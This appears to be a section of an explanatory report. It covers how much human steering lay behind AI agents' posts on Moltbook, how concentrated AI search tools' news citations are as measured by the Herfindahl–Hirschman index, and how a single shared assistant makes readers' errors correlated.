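### How much of Moltbook was human-directed

Estimates of human involvement rely on indirect evidence. Li reasoned that an agent running on a timer should post at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting it. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were in between.

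Irregular timing is a weak sign of human control, however. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active persistent accounts had irregular timing, although many acted so fast that they must have been automated. The busiest typically waited 0.012 seconds between actions. A script that posts in bursts and then pauses looks irregular even if nobody is prompting it.

Li also used a 44-hour shutdown as a test, because owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. Irregular accounts came back first, as one would expect if people were watching them closely. But the owner of a spam script might reconnect it just as quickly.

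*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates from posting patterns and profile disclosures that only 15–20% of active posters had some human steering. The true share is uncertain and depends on what counts as steering, since people wrote both the checklist and the agents' personality files.

A few operators can also distort the statistics. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the early data, almost all of them on 5 February. These accounts mainly commented on new posts with few upvotes, which could have inflated Li's finding that 85.9% of first contacts between agents happened on such posts.

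### Which sites AI search tools cite

An assistant that searches the web chooses sources for its user. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search tools cited an average of 4.3 pages from 3.4 sites per answer, while ordinary search engines returned 10.3 pages from 7.3 sites. AI search tools may still cite as many sites overall, because different answers could cite different sites.

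*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) measures overall concentration for news sites in 76 countries with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. With shares in percent, ten equal outlets give an HHI of 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a single outlet gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal outlets that would give the same HHI.

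In the median country, citations were more concentrated than visits to the same sites for all five AI systems. The last column applies each ratio to a hypothetical country where visits are as concentrated as if they were split equally among ten outlets.

| AI system | HHI of citations divided by HHI of visits | Equivalent number of equal outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 4.8 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 6.3 |
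| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 6.4 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 7.4 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 8.1 |

These ratios compare citations with visits from all routes, not with ordinary search results. Earlier audits summarised in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that ordinary search also favours a few popular news outlets. AI search tools usually rely on a search engine, so some of their concentration may come from it. They also cite few sources per answer, which may make some extra concentration unavoidable. The data come mostly from English questions, with an emphasis on the United States.

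Popularity explains only part of which outlets the systems cite. The typical correlation between an outlet's rank by visits and its rank by citations was 0.51. If popularity were all that two systems had in common, their citation rankings would correlate at about 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26. The actual correlation was 0.65, so something besides popularity also leads them to the same outlets.

Quality could explain this, since reliable outlets may deserve more citations than their traffic suggests. So could similar training data, shared search indexes, or licensing deals that give AI companies access to certain publishers. Carragher and Carley didn't measure quality or licensing, so their data can't separate these explanations. But when people asked questions in their country's own language, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic, which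 is hard to attribute to quality alone. Russia and China accounted for most of this difference.

Carragher and Carley also estimate that if all visits from search followed the citations in Google's AI Overviews, concentration among owners of US news sites would rise by 33%, compared with 10% from the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. This scenario is not a forecast, and readers click on only about one in twenty cited links. An outlet can therefore inform many people through an assistant while few of them visit its site.

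### One choice copied by ten million readers

Suppose ten million people want to know about an event, and each of 1,000 sources gets it wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. If the readers choose their sources independently, about 500,000 are misled on average, and usually between 360,000 and 640,000. If they all use the same assistant, which relies on one source, there is a 95% chance that nobody is misled and a 5% chance that all ten million are. The average is still 500,000, so an individual reader is no worse off. But the readers can no longer correct one another, because they are either all right or all wrong.

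The same thing happens when people estimate a number, such as the cost of a policy. Let each source's expected squared error be 1, with independent and unbiased errors. If each reader adopts one source's estimate, the expected squared error of the readers' average belief is

s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where sᵢ is the share of readers who rely on source i. Apart from the scale, this is the HHI. Doubling the HHI therefore doubles this error.

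| How readers get their estimate | Typical reader's error | Error of the average belief |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses one of 1,000 sources independently | 1 | 0.001 |
| 10% use an assistant that relies on one source | 1 | 0.011 |
| 40% use it | 1 | 0.16 |
| Everyone uses it | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone uses an assistant that averages 4 sources | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Everyone uses an assistant that averages 100 sources | 0.01 | 0.01 |

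When 40% of readers share one source, the population's average belief is about as accurate as if everyone were spread over six sources. Golub and Jackson's condition for accurate groups also fails, because that source keeps a fixed share of the influence however many people there are.

The last two rows show that a shared assistant can also help. A person can't read 100 accounts of every event, but an assistant could, and each reader would be far better informed than someone who chose a single source. The measured average of 3.4 cited sites is closer to the row with four sources. But an assistant may read more sites than it cites, and sites that copy one another count as fewer independent sources.

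Using several assistants restores some of the lost independence, but less than you would expect from the number of companies, because their citations overlap so much. Two assistants that rely on the same outlet would repeat its mistakes at the same time.

A shared choice also magnifies small differences between sources. Suppose 51% of readers would choose outlet A and 49% outlet B. An assistant that always picks the more popular choice sends everyone to A. If an update makes B look slightly better, everyone switches at once. In Bala and Goyal's model, the network reaches the ring only because some users keep their links while others change theirs. Ten million people who rely on the same model would instead change their links together, even if each had a separate personal agent.
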